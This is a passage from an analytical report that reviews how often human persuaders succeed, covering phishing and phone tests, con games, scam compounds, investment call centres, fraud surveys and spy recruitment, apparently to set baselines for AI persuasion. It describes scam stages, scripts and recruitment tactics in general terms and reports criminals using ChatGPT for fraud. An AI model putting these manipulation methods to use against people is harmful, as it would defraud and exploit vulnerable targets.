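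Positive Technologies describes the ten projects as its largest and most illustrative. That is a reasonable way to choose examples, but it makes the projects a poor basis for estimating an average, because one in which hardly anybody fell for the emails would probably have been left out.

The best-known commercial figure concerns the effect of adding a phone call. According to IBM's *Why phishing is still the top attack method*, 17.8% of people click when IBM's testers send them a targeted email, and 53.2% do when the testers also call. KnowBe4's *Multi-Medium Phishing Tactics Increase Attack Effectiveness by 300%* traces the figures to an IBM report from 2022. (The title is wrong. A rise from 17.8% to 53.2% is an increase of about 200%.)

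A call could well have a large effect. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson point out that people in a live conversation feel pressure to respond quickly, whereas an email gives them time to think. But some of IBM's difference probably has other causes. Somebody who gets an email and then a call has been prompted twice, so a second email might also have raised the rate. The companies that pay for calls may also differ from those that pay only for emails. And the 53.2% measures only clicks, so it doesn't show how many people would give a caller their password.

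The table lists these figures alongside those from the large workplace studies in the previous section. It also includes a figure from the phishing-test company Cofense, which *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing* cites. All the Twente figures are for people who received no warning.

| Source | What the target did | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Twente, in person | Handed over an office key | 162 employees, some warned | 59% |
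| University of Twente, phone | Installed software | 92 employees, some warned | 40% |
| Bullée and colleagues, email | Gave personal information | 593 employees | 19% general, 29% personalised |
| IBM | Clicked | Clients' employees | 17.8% email, 53.2% email and call |
| Positive Technologies | Took a risky action | 3,332 emails | 17% |
| Cofense | Took a risky action | 135 million emails | 12% |
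| Lain and colleagues | Took a dangerous action | 14,733 employees, eight emails each | 4.1% of emails |
| Ho and colleagues | Clicked | 19,789 employees | 1.8% to 30.8%, depending on the email |
| Verizon (2026) | Clicked | Simulated attacks by many companies | Median 1.4% email, 2% phone and text |

The rates range from 1.4% to 59%, and the operators' skill probably explains little of the variation. Some of the highest rates come from experimenters who followed a script. They spoke live with one person at a time, on a campus where a request from a stranger may not seem odd. The lowest rates come from routine emails to people whose employers test them regularly.

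Cofense's 12% for 2017 and 2018 and Verizon's 1.4% for 2026 measure different things, so the drop between them doesn't show that employees have become much harder to fool, though they may have. Cofense's figure is a share of all emails and covers several kinds of risky behaviour. Verizon's is the median click rate across campaigns, so a few very successful campaigns would barely change it, but they would raise a figure like Cofense's. Between those years, nearly a third of the people who received one email at UCSD Health clicked.

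The phone figure compares the median phone campaign with the median email campaign. The campaigns took place at different companies with different pretexts, and the phone group includes text messages. The figure therefore doesn't support the conclusion of Keepnet, a company that contributed data to Verizon's comparison and sells simulated phone attacks, that the median employee is about 40% more likely to fall for a phone call than for an email, all else equal. Verizon's researchers wrote that they "struggled to find companies" that run voice simulations, as Help Net Security reports. The few that do may be unusually worried about phone attacks, or unusually good at stopping them.

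Social-Engineer's *2024 State of Vishing Report* (2024) draws on more than 104,000 calls by the company's own certified staff and is meant to show how success rates have changed. A dataset this large could support a baseline for professionals if it separated small requests from large ones and counted each person only once. An average over all the calls would hide the difference between small and large requests, just as an average over ten different phishing emails hides the differences between the emails.

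### Whether such tests are worth running

In *Don't include social engineering in penetration tests* (2017), the software developer Jacob Kaplan-Moss argues that companies should forbid testers from deceiving their staff. He says the purpose of a test is to find unknown weaknesses that the company can then fix. If an employee falls for a tester's phishing email, the company learns that its employees can be phished, which is true of every company. The usual response is more training, and he doubts that training helps. The post now carries a notice that it may be out of date and that he may no longer agree with it.

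He also thinks the tests do harm. Employees who fall for them feel terrible, and he has seen companies reprimand them formally and, in one case, in front of the whole staff. Some testers behave far worse than any contract allows. He knows of some who threatened support staff and one who repeatedly followed an employee home to attack her home network. She called the police because she thought she had a stalker. He estimates that half of the tests with social engineering he has come across involved behaviour that was borderline at best, though he grants that his sample may be biased and the true share could be 5% or 10%.

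Testers had already argued the opposite. Social-Engineer wrote in 2016 that a good test finds specific weaknesses, such as information that has leaked online, and gives the client material for staff training. It added that, in its experience, companies that regularly test their staff with fake emails and calls often do better against them. Leigh-Anne Galloway of Positive Technologies similarly recommended regular training and tests of how well each employee follows the rules. Both companies sell such tests, and neither compares tested companies with similar untested ones.

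Independent evidence on training is mixed. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* describes a pooled analysis in which trained people outperformed untrained people by 0.75 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. But 48 of the studies measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions, while only 33 measured behaviour, and some of those relied on self-reports. Intentions are a weak guide to behaviour, given how badly the Dutch researchers predicted their own. The result at UCSD Health, based on real clicks among almost 20,000 people, is closer to Kaplan-Moss's view.

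Kaplan-Moss seems right that a company learns little from being told that somebody clicked, since with enough employees somebody nearly always will. His argument is weaker against tests that record how many people the tester approached, what each was asked to do and how many refused. A company can know that some of its employees will comply without knowing whether a particular employee will do so 2% or 40% of the time, or how much a warning would change that.

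He suggests that companies choose one employee who agrees to give the testers their password. The testers then act as if they had stolen it, and the company learns how quickly it notices. This is kinder to the staff and probably teaches the security team more. But if companies switched to this method, their tests would no longer produce data on influence, because the employee has agreed in advance to comply.

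## Con artists, fraud and romance scams

Fraud is the best evidence that operators can get people to do things that badly hurt them, because a victim may lose a house, while an employee who falls for a tester's phone call risks only an awkward talk with a manager. It is weaker evidence of how often operators succeed, because fraudsters hide their records and most of the people they approach never tell anyone.

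### The long con

The American linguist David Maurer got to know professional swindlers while studying their slang, and described their methods in *The Big Con* (1940). A short con takes whatever money the target is carrying, while a long con has the target go and get more.

This took a team. One member, the roper, looked for well-off strangers, often on trains and ocean liners, and befriended one. He then introduced the stranger to the inside man, who claimed to have a dishonest but certain way of making money. In one version, called the wire, the inside man said he could get horse race results before the bookmakers did. The betting shop where the target used this information (the "big store") was fake, and its clerks and customers all worked for the swindlers.

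The team first let the target win a small bet and paid him in real cash, which they called the convincer. They then sent him to raise as much money as he could, lost it for him through a supposed mistake, and hurried him out of town. Bribes kept the local police from interfering.

The roper wanted somebody who had money and was willing to profit from a crooked scheme. Greed made such a person more likely to accept the story, and they were less likely to report the swindle because they felt guilty about their own part in it. Ropers could drop anyone unsuitable and lose only the time spent talking. Maurer doesn't say how many people they dropped, so we can't tell from his book how a random train passenger would have responded.

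It is also unclear how much of the persuasion came from talk. The target could see other customers winning large sums, and he had won some money himself. No single operator, however skilled, could have staged that alone. An AI system that only exchanges messages with a target has a harder job than the inside man did, unless someone also sets up the equivalent of a big store for it.

### Frank Abagnale's story

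Maurer's informants were con men describing their own trade, and con men are not the most reliable witnesses. Frank Abagnale is the best-known example of an unreliable one. In his memoir *Catch Me If You Can* (1980), written with Stan Redding and later filmed by Steven Spielberg, he says he posed as an airline pilot, a doctor, a lawyer and a university teacher before he turned 21, and cashed $2.5 million in bad cheques.

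Alan Logan, in *The Greatest Hoax on Earth* (2020), used prison and court records to argue that most of this never happened. According to the records, Abagnale was in a New York prison for most of the time between the ages of 17 and 20, in the middle of his supposed career. A federal court later convicted him over forged airline cheques totalling less than $1,500. Abagnale has said that his co-writer exaggerated parts of the story.

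Con artists' memoirs leave out the failures, and if Logan is right, Abagnale's successes were largely fiction too, though people have cited him for decades as proof of what one charming liar can do. Evidence about skilled fraudsters has to come from people with less reason to exaggerate, or from records that the fraudsters never meant to publish.

### Inside the scam compounds

Many of today's long cons are run from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups force trafficked workers to defraud strangers by text message. The workers practise romance-baiting, in which they build an emotional bond with a target over weeks and then steer the target into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, and most of those were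 trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

The insiders described three stages. In the first, workers message large numbers of strangers, for example with a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number. They ask anyone who replies about their age, job, family and experience of investing, and the team decides whether to continue. The second stage is weeks or months of daily friendly or romantic messages. In the third, senior staff introduce the target to a fake trading platform, show them fake profits, let them withdraw a little real money, and then press them to invest more and more.

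The small withdrawal serves as Maurer's convincer, and the trading platform as his big store. Such a store is now much cheaper to set up. One trafficked worker had heard that a copy of such a platform cost little more than $200.

In one scam division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on first contact and trust-building. The other 13% handled strategy, money laundering and technical systems as well as the final stage, so fewer than 13% of staff persuaded targets to hand over their savings. Gressel and colleagues apply the 87% figure to scam labour in general, although it comes from this one division.

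The front-line workers don't seem to need much skill. Many arrive with no experience, and they work from detailed playbooks under the threat of violence if they miss their quotas. One survivor recalled scripted dialogues that "we just had to copy and paste" and extensive training in how to manipulate people emotionally. The playbooks make results more consistent and less dependent on each worker's social skills. An AI system that matched these workers would only have matched coerced beginners with good scripts, though that level of individual skill is apparently enough for the business.

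Selection explains much of the rest of the compounds' success. Workers drop people who have little money, reply rarely, keep raising doubts or fail to form a bond. This fits Herley's argument that fraudsters reserve their effort for the people most likely to pay, although the compounds screen people by questioning them rather than by sending an absurd first message. By the time a senior specialist takes over, the target has money and has trusted an invented friend for weeks. A specialist might succeed with most such targets and still be unable to persuade a stranger.

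Insiders consistently said that the final stage goes to the most skilled operators because it requires improvising and reading the target's emotions closely, and one mistake can waste weeks of work. That is plausible, but managers may also keep this stage for themselves because it is when the money changes hands. Nobody has compared specialists with beginners on similar targets. Most of the people interviewed had worked only on the earlier stages, so they would have known the specialists mainly by reputation.

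In 34 interviews from late 2024 on, every scam insider reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers commonly used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies from the chat history, and face-swapping software let them pose as someone else on short video calls. A minority described trials in which one worker used AI to talk to several targets at once. None reported that AI ran the whole trust-building stage, let alone the whole fraud.

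In 2024 and 2025, the insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. Gressel and colleagues expected falling prices to change this. The models' ability may not have been much of an obstacle, since an AI agent outperformed human operators in the same team's week-long trust experiment. Any success rate from these compounds since late 2024 probably reflects people working with AI assistance, so it can't serve as a purely human baseline.

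### The call centres' own figures

The compound interviews contain no success rates, but a leak from another branch of the industry does. In March 2025 the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), Swedish Television and 32 other media partners published *Scam Empire*, an investigation of two call-centre groups that sold fake investments by phone. A group in Georgia had about 85 employees and took $35.3 million from more than 6,000 people in under three years, according to Qurium's *Scam Empire FAQ*. The other, with offices in Israel and several European countries, had at least 480 employees and took over $247 million from nearly 27,000 people in four years. (Qurium is a Swedish non-profit that worked on the investigation.)

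Most victims came through online adverts, often with a false celebrity endorsement. People who clicked could leave their phone number on a form, and an agent called them back, sometimes within minutes. Qurium (2025) found internal "conversion reports" in the larger group's files. According to these reports, 7% of the people who signed up made a first deposit, normally of about $250.

This is a rare example of a success rate that fraudsters calculated for their own use. The group paid its marketing companies for each depositor they brought in, so it had good reason to count carefully. But the rate covers only people who had seen an advert for easy profits and asked for a call. Nobody knows how many others saw the advert and ignored it. If one viewer in 1,000 asked for a call, the rate per viewer would be 0.007%.

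The payments to marketers show how much a willing target is worth. Qurium's *The Hunt* reports that the group paid roughly $1,000 for each person who made the $250 deposit, because it expected to take at least $14,000 from the average victim. Its total takings divided by its number of victims is about $9,100. At $1,000 each, 27,000 victims would have cost $27 million, or 11% of takings, which is consistent with Qurium's separate estimate that at least 10% went on marketing.

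As in the compounds, juniors handled the first stage, reading from a script. A "retention agent" then took over and stayed in touch with the victim, often for six months or more. Qurium's *The Milking* describes these agents as mostly in their twenties and seeming to know little about trading. A senior colleague, the "whisperer", listened in and told new agents what to say, which they repeated word for word. When an agent got nowhere, another took over. One team leader suggested of a Canadian who had stopped investing, "Maybe he will open up with a girl".

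So the operator in these cases was a team with a coach, a script and several personalities to try. Comparing one AI conversation with such a team's results would understate what the AI could do with similar support. Comparing an AI that had this support with one unaided human would also be unfair.

The Georgian files also include recordings of more than a million calls, according to The Irish Times' *I'll have to tell my husband I've lost all our money* (2025). There were about 6,000 victims in the same period, or about one for every 170 calls. The rate per person called must be higher, because the agents called many people repeatedly. The recordings total just over 20,000 hours, so the average call lasted little more than a minute, and most can't have involved much persuasion.

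Reporters contacted more than 200 of the people listed as investors, and 206 said the call centres had defrauded them. Their confirmed losses came to over $20 million, or about $97,000 each, more than ten times the average in the files. Either the reporters sought out the worst cases, or people who had lost a lot were easier to find and more willing to talk. Anyone who judged the call centres' persuasive power by the victims in the news would therefore overestimate it.

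### Approached, engaged, paid

Surveys can include people who saw through a fraud, so they can measure separately how many targets engage and how many of those lose money. In *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles consumer complaints. The FINRA Foundation, an investor-education charity, funded the research. 47% of respondents had not engaged with the fraudster, 30% had engaged but lost nothing, and 23% had lost money. This means 43% of those who engaged lost money.

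The rates varied widely by type of scam. The last column in this table is the share who lost money divided by the share who engaged.

| Type of scam | Engaged | Lost money | Lost money, of those who engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online purchase | 84% | 47% | 56% |
| Employment | 81% | 25% | 31% |
| Tech support | 64% | 32% | 50% |
| Fake cheque or money order | 64% | 22% | 34% |
| Sweepstakes, lottery or prize | 59% | 15% | 25% |
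| Debt collection | 38% | 12% | 32% |
| Phishing | 18% | 4% | 22% |
| Tax collection | 15% | 3% | 20% |

The share of people who engaged varies almost sixfold between scams, while the share of engaged people who then paid varies less than threefold. Much of the difference in how well scams work therefore seems to arise before any real conversation. Victims of fake online shops were already looking for something to buy and may never have exchanged a word with the fraudster. The risk of losing money also varied greatly with how the scam began. Of people who first encountered it on social media, 53% lost money, compared with 11% of those who got a phone call.

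None of these percentages applies to the general public, because few people report a scam they ignored. The survey also attracted people with larger losses. The median loss was $600, compared with $152 among all reports to the same service in 2018.

The findings on other people's involvement are more useful for a baseline. A fifth of those who engaged said a bank, shop or other organisation had tried to stop the scam, and about half of this group lost nothing. People who had nobody to discuss the offer with were more likely to pay. A fraudster has to persuade the target and also keep them from listening to others, such as a bank clerk or a daughter. This second problem doesn't arise in an experiment where one participant chats with one persuader for ten minutes.

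Official complaint figures can be used for a similar calculation, with similar problems. Among people who reported a fraud to the FTC, the share who had lost money rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024, while the number of reports stayed about the same. Fraudsters may have become more persuasive, or victims may have become more willing to report. In 2025, only about a fifth of the roughly one million reports of fraudsters impersonating a company or official involved a loss (Quartz, 2026).

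National surveys that don't depend on complaints give a rate per person. A 2019 study that the FINRA Foundation cites found that nearly 16% of American consumers lose money to scams each year. That sounds like a high success rate until one considers how many attempts each person receives. Suppose, as a guess, that the average is 200 a year. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to work, the chance p that any one succeeds follows from:

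1 − (1 − p)^200 = 0.16

This gives p ≈ 0.09%, or about one success in 1,150 attempts. At 1,000 attempts a year, p would be under 0.02%. Fraud can therefore be very common even though almost every attempt fails. Most attempts are mass-produced messages, so we can infer little from this result about how often a skilled operator succeeds when concentrating on one person.

Romance fraud is rarer and harder to count. Whitty and Buchanan's *The Online Romance Scam* (2012) estimated from a survey of about 2,000 British adults that some 230,000 Britons may have been victims at some point. That estimate implies only about a dozen victims in the sample. City of London Police's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply* reports that British police received 10,784 reports of romance fraud in 2025, up 29% from the year before. Police think greater willingness to report explains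 part of the rise. Neither figure shows how many people the fraudsters courted without success.

### A fake scam in Chicago

Researchers at Rush University Medical Center ran a fake scam themselves, which let them record failed attempts as well as successful ones (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023, *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*). They invented a government agency called the US Retirement Protection Task Force and, in late 2021, used it to approach 644 people from a long-running study of ageing in the Chicago area. The average age was 85.6, and 78% were women. An ethics board approved the deception, and the participants didn't know about it in advance.

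The agency claimed to have noticed unusual activity on a file linked to the person's Social Security and Medicare benefits. It sent everyone two letters, emailed the 223 people whose addresses the researchers had, and had a live caller try twice to reach each person by phone. The caller asked whether the person had authorised the activity and requested personal information to confirm their identity.

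Of the 644 participants, 441 (68.5%) neither answered the call nor rang the number in the letter. Another 97 (15.1%) talked to the caller but were sceptical and gave no information. The remaining 106 (16.4%) count as "converted" in the paper, though the term is a little strong because it includes people who merely talked to the caller without expressing doubt. About 12% of all participants gave personal information, and nearly 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Among the 203 people who spoke to the caller, 52% converted, about 38% gave personal information and roughly 15% gave the four digits.

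The experiment comes closer to targeted influence than the surveys or the call-centre files, because the researchers fixed the list of targets beforehand. The greatest obstacle was reaching those people by phone, and a real fraudster would be unlikely to stop after two attempts, as the researchers did.

Of the 17 people who called the agency themselves, 12 (71%) converted, compared with 94 of the 186 (51%) who answered a call. With so few callers, the gap could be due to chance, but it would be expected if people who respond to a letter already half believe it. The call centres' registration forms select people in much the same way.

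People who converted knew less about scams on average than the others, and had lower financial literacy than the sceptics. Age, education and loneliness made no significant difference within this group. Of the converted, 6.7% reported having been defrauded before, against 12.6% of the sceptics, but this difference wasn't significant either. If the difference is real, people may learn from losing money to fraud, or the most trusting people may not notice when someone cheats them. In either case, asking about past fraud would be a poor way to find vulnerable people.

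Yu and colleagues think their figures are too low, since real fraudsters impersonate agencies that people have heard of. But the figures could also be too high, because the caller asked for information rather than money, and people who volunteer for yearly medical assessments may be more cooperative than most. The results also can't be generalized to working-age adults. Because the experiment didn't compare different callers, it measures how vulnerable the targets were but provides almost no evidence of how much difference a more skilled caller would have made.

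### What the losses measure

Reports on fraud usually lead with the money. The losses in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) come from 1,008,597 complaints, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). Such totals measure harm and not success per attempt, because the total loss L is the product of three quantities:

L = N × p × m

Here N is the number of attempts, p is the share that succeed and m is the average loss per success. If 100 victims lose $100,000 each, the total is $10 million whether the fraudsters approached 1,000 people (a success rate of 10%) or ten million (0.001%). A rise in losses could come from more attempts, better persuasion or richer victims.

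British bank data have the same limitation. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) normally counts a case only if somebody lost money, so its case numbers leave out failed attempts and cannot show how often fraudsters succeed.

The average loss m can affect total losses more than any other factor. Complaints involving cryptocurrency made up 18% of the FBI's total for 2025 but 54% of the losses, at about $63,000 each. By type of crime, the FBI recorded $8.6 billion in losses to investment fraud and $929 million to romance and other confidence fraud. These totals don't measure how persuasive each type of fraudster is, because romance-baiting could fit either category and an investment is a better excuse for a large transfer than a plane ticket is.

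A few victims also account for much of the money. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, an average of about $17,500 for each person who lost money, but the median loss was $700. The FTC attributes part of the recent rise in total fraud losses to a sharp increase in the number of people who report losing $100,000 or more (The Spokesman-Review, *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*).

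### One victim, many payments

Losses give some indication of how deeply an operator influenced a victim if we know how the victim paid, since each additional payment is another chance to stop. Customers of the British bank TSB who fell for romance fraud made 11 payments on average and lost £7,500 before discovering the truth, according to FF News.

Suppose that after each payment there is a fixed chance q that the victim makes another. The average number of payments per victim is then 1/(1 − q), so an average of 11 means q = 10/11, or about 91%. In the call centres, only 7% of people who had asked for a call made a first payment, so getting the first payment seems to be much harder than getting the next one.

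The 91% figure is rough. A victim may split one large transfer into several payments, and a few people who pay fifty times would raise the average. The bank also knows only about cases that came to light, and someone who sent £50 once and lost interest may never have realised it was fraud. Even so, a typical victim clearly does far more than make one impulsive mistake.

The call-centre files show a similar pattern. The first deposit was about $250, and the average loss in the larger group was about $9,100, or 36 times as much. Agents urged people to borrow from friends, take out loans and sell property, and coached them to mislead their banks about what a transfer was for. Victims who did so had gone well beyond complying with a single request. But the average may again combine two very different groups. If 90% of victims had stopped after the first $250 and the other 10% had lost about $89,000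 each, the average would still be about $9,100.

Part of this depth comes from the victim's situation, not the operator's talent. People who have paid want their money back, and the fraudster tells them that one more payment will release it. A victim who has kept the investment secret from a spouse has even more reason to hope this is true. An operator with a fixed target gets none of this help at the start, because it depends on a first payment that the target may never make.

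The influence also wears off. After some victims realised they had been scammed, a "recovery department" contacted them. Its staff posed as lawyers or financial regulators and offered to get the money back for a fee. Qurium found that this second fraud did not seem to work very well, because the victims had no money left and had become much more suspicious.

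## Intelligence recruitment and other campaigns to win over one chosen person

Fraudsters can usually drop a difficult target and look for an easier one. An intelligence service that wants a particular secret has to win over one of the few people who can get at it. It may spend years on that person, who must betray an employer or a country and risk prison or death. Spy recruitment is therefore closer to influencing a fixed target than fraud or security testing is, although recruiters have more choice of target than one might expect.

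### How an officer recruits a spy

In CIA usage, an agent is an outsider who supplies secrets, and a case officer is the CIA employee who recruits and directs the agent. Burkett, in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), divides the case officer's work into six steps. The officer first spots people who might have information that analysts or policymakers want, then assesses whether they really have access to it and what motivates them. Next, the officer develops a relationship with one of them and tries out small requests before recruiting that person. The officer then trains and handles the agent, often for years, until the officer passes the agent to a colleague or ends the relationship.

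By the time an officer proposes recruitment, the target has often already done something small for them. In Burkett's example, the target hands over an internal telephone directory, which makes the next request look like more of the same. The officer has also had many chances to back out. The Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, told its recruiters to "sound by half-suggestions" and to leave themselves a way out in case the target refused.

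An officer who works like this proposes espionage mainly to people who seem ready to accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer spots 100 people, builds relationships with ten and proposes espionage to three, two of whom agree. The officer succeeded with 67% of proposals, 20% of relationships and 2% of the people spotted. The 67% mostly reflects how well the officer judges when to ask.

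The spotting step also gives the officer some choice of target. Several hundred engineers may know how a submarine works, and the officer can pick the one who is in debt. Helmut Müller-Enbergs, a historian of East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, reconstructs a case from Potsdam in *Aktenlage*, a collection edited by Henke and Engelmann. The Stasi decided that it needed an informer among the city's Catholics, and wrote a description of the person it wanted before it had anyone in mind. It then noticed a suitable woman while questioning her as a witness in another matter. Captain Wolfram Lehmann collected her personnel file, earlier informers' reports on her and details of her relatives before he arranged a first conversation. Within weeks she agreed to inform, on condition that he respect her religious feelings.

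### Two accounts of why people spy

Case officers traditionally explain why people spy with the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces it to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. Examples of each motive are easy to find. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for about $2.7 million, while Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years without pay because she believed in the cause.

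Burkett thinks MICE has outlived its usefulness. It encourages officers to look for weaknesses they can use to control someone, and this can backfire. An agent who spies out of conviction may resent an officer who treats them as hired help. Coerced agents tend to be angry and do the minimum, so CIA training discourages coercion.

His replacement, RASCLS, consists of six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini:

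- reciprocation: people feel they should return a favour
- authority: they defer to someone who seems to represent a powerful organisation
- scarcity: they value an opportunity more if it may soon disappear
- commitment and consistency: having agreed to something small, they find it harder to refuse something larger
- liking: they say yes more readily to people who resemble them and enjoy their company
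- social proof: they take their cue from what others have done

The two lists are compatible because MICE describes the target's motives and RASCLS describes what the officer does. For example, an officer could use reciprocation on somebody who needs money.

Burkett prefers RASCLS partly because it rests on decades of experiments. But those experiments involve small requests, and he illustrates them with a boy scout who sold Cialdini two chocolate bars after offering him more expensive circus tickets. No experiment has tested whether the same principles work when someone is asked to commit treason. His espionage examples explain known successes, such as the suggestion that the Soviet officer Pyotr Popov spied partly because his case officer reminded him of his older brother. Like the attack scenarios in social engineers' books, they leave out the failures, so readers can't tell from them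 which principles help.

Burkett also writes that the CIA has officers whom colleagues call "natural recruiters", and that the agency's trainers don't understand these officers' skills well. He doesn't say how much more often they succeed than other officers. That comparison would be the most useful for a human baseline, but it would have to account for the possibility that the best officers get the most promising targets, or the hardest.

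### Americans who spied

The best public numbers on spies come from PERSEREC, a research centre of the US Department of Defense. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) used open sources to study 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, including those stopped before they could pass on any information. She could establish for 207 of them whether they had volunteered or been recruited.

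| Began spying | Volunteered | Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | Recruited by a friend or relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34 | 26 | 7 |
| 1980–1989 | 47 | 15 | 12 |
| 1990–2015 | 39 | 16 | 11 |
| Total | 120 | 57 | 30 |

Fifty-eight percent volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited only 28%, and friends and relatives recruited the other 14%. Friends and relatives started with the trust that a case officer needs months to build, so their successes are poor evidence of professional skill.

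Counting volunteers as recruits makes recruiters look more skilled than they are. The Soviet Union got some of its most valuable American secrets from Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer whom no recruiter had identified or cultivated. In 1985, facing bankruptcy, he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered information for $50,000, intending to do it only once. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who dealt with him, paid the money and told him that the KGB's one concern was his security, and that to protect him it needed to know who might betray him. Ames wrote out a list of practically every CIA source in the Soviet Union and went on spying until his arrest in 1994.

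Cherkashin seems to have persuaded Ames, who had sold secrets once, to keep spying for years, which is a considerable feat of influence. But Ames had already chosen to sell secrets, which most people would never do. The account also comes from Cherkashin's memoir, and a retired spy handler has much the same reasons to polish a story as a retired con man.

The 58% may be misleading because it covers only known cases. Of the 120 volunteers, 58 began by contacting a foreign embassy, although press reports had widely publicized that the FBI watches the embassies they were most likely to contact. Someone recruited and trained by a professional may be harder to catch. If the authorities discovered 60% of volunteers but only 20% of recruits, the 120 known volunteers would represent 200 in total and the 57 known recruits would represent 285, so recruits would outnumber volunteers. Herbig says there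 are undoubtedly undiscovered cases, but no one can say how many of each kind.

### Why nobody counts the refusals

PERSEREC's database contains no Americans who turned down a foreign intelligence service. Many such people probably never realised what was happening, because the officer lost interest before asking for anything improper. Others may keep quiet for fear of losing their security clearance. If they do report the approach, their government may keep it secret so that it can watch the foreign officer or ask the target to pretend to cooperate.

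An intelligence service can be wrong even about its apparent successes. After the Cuban intelligence officer Florentino Aspillaga defected in 1987, the CIA learned that dozens of Cubans it believed it had recruited had worked for Havana all along, according to *Castro's Secrets* (2012) by Brian Latell, a former CIA analyst. Until then, the CIA's files would have shown a long run of successful recruitments.

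### What the Stasi's files contain

When East Germany collapsed, the Stasi left behind one of the most complete recruitment records of any fallen secret police force. It had about 189,000 informers in 1989, or one for about every 90 citizens, according to the Bundesarchiv's *The unofficial collaborators of the MfS*. *Citizen Spies*, a DW report on research by Müller-Enbergs, puts the total over the Stasi's existence at 620,000.

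These numbers are very large, but they again include only people who agreed, so they can't be used to work out how many refused. The Stasi's 189,000 informers could have come from 210,000 requests if 10% of the people asked had refused, or from 1.89 million if 90% had.

Manfred Hempel, a senior Stasi officer, wrote a doctoral dissertation on why citizens agreed to inform. His survey covered five subjects, one of which was the motives of people who refused or broke off contact. Those motives don't show how many people refused, and a survey by the secret police is a poor way to learn either. People who had refused on principle, for example, would have been unwise to tell a Stasi officer so.

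It is also hard to say how many informers the Stasi forced to cooperate. According to DW, Müller-Enbergs found that political ideals were the main motive, that money played a minor role and that blackmail was rare. The archive's summary of Hempel's dissertation broadly agrees, but adds that the Stasi exploited private emergencies, compromising material and fear, and did so comparatively often in the 1950s and 1960s. The categories overlap in practice. In the Potsdam case, Lehmann recorded the woman's motives as "common interests" and the wish to make amends for breaking the law, but the state could also have punished her for that offence.

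One of Hempel's tables compares how Stasi informers felt about their work. Among those recruited through political conviction, 79.1% called it honourable, compared with 53.8% of those recruited with compromising material. Informers in the second group who called the work honourable may have come to believe in what they were pressured into doing, or they may have given that answer because the Stasi was asking the questions and held the compromising material.

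Even the count of successes is less reliable than it looks. Another contributor to *Aktenlage*, Bernd Schäfer, examined files on Catholic clergy and church staff. Stasi officers often registered a priest as an informer only because he was willing to talk to them again. Many of these priests had their bishop's permission for the talks or were negotiating on the church's behalf. One Stasi captain apparently invented reports of meetings with a registered informer who no longer wanted to talk to him, which made a failed recruitment look like a continuing success.

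Stasi officers had good reason to inflate the figures, because their superiors counted recruits. In August 1954 senior officers calculated that, at the current pace, half of all East Germans would have been informers at some point by 1963. In 1957 the leadership considered 90% of the information from informers unusable. Like fraudsters, officers with a quota and a free choice chose easy targets. They liked to recruit members of the ruling party, who were easy to persuade. Rules introduced in 1968 allowed this only in justified exceptional cases, but the minister was still complaining about it in 1975.

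Stasi officers represented a state that controlled people's jobs, travel and university places. A citizen who agreed to inform may have been responding to that power far more than to anything the officer said. So we can't judge from the Stasi's record how persuasive its officers were, and applying that record to an operator with no power over the target would be risky.

### Approaches through LinkedIn

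Western security agencies have published figures that count approaches but not successes. When the UK government launched an app to help officials check suspicious contacts, it quoted Ken McCallum, head of the domestic security service MI5, who said MI5 had seen over 10,000 disguised approaches by foreign spies on professional networking sites. TechRadar's *MI5 claims Chinese spies are using LinkedIn to steal Western secrets* gives a later figure of more than 20,000 people. The German security service BfV reported in December 2017 that Chinese intelligence had used false LinkedIn profiles to contact more than 10,000 Germans. Hui's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* (2025) reports an alert about Chinese nationals who used LinkedIn to contact members of parliament "at scale".

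An approach may be just a request to connect, which many people accept from strangers every week. If 20 of the 20,000 people approached in Britain eventually passed on secrets, the success rate was 0.1%, and the foreign service might still be very pleased. Sending messages in such numbers works much like phishing. The campaign to win over one person starts only after someone has replied and proved useful.

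In 2017, a supposed headhunter contacted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer with money troubles, on LinkedIn. Within months Mallory had travelled to China twice and sent classified information to Chinese intelligence. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who worked for Chinese intelligence, posted a job advertisement for an invented consulting firm and received more than 400 CVs, most of them from Americans with security clearances. The court papers describe three Americans who wrote reports for him.

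Three out of 400 is 0.75%, but that isn't Yeo's success rate, because he may have pursued only a few of the applicants and the prosecutors may not have described everyone who helped him. He also told the people who wrote for him that the reports were for clients in Asia, not for the Chinese government. They did what he wanted without agreeing to spy, so their decision was much easier than Mallory's.

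### The "Mr Big" operations

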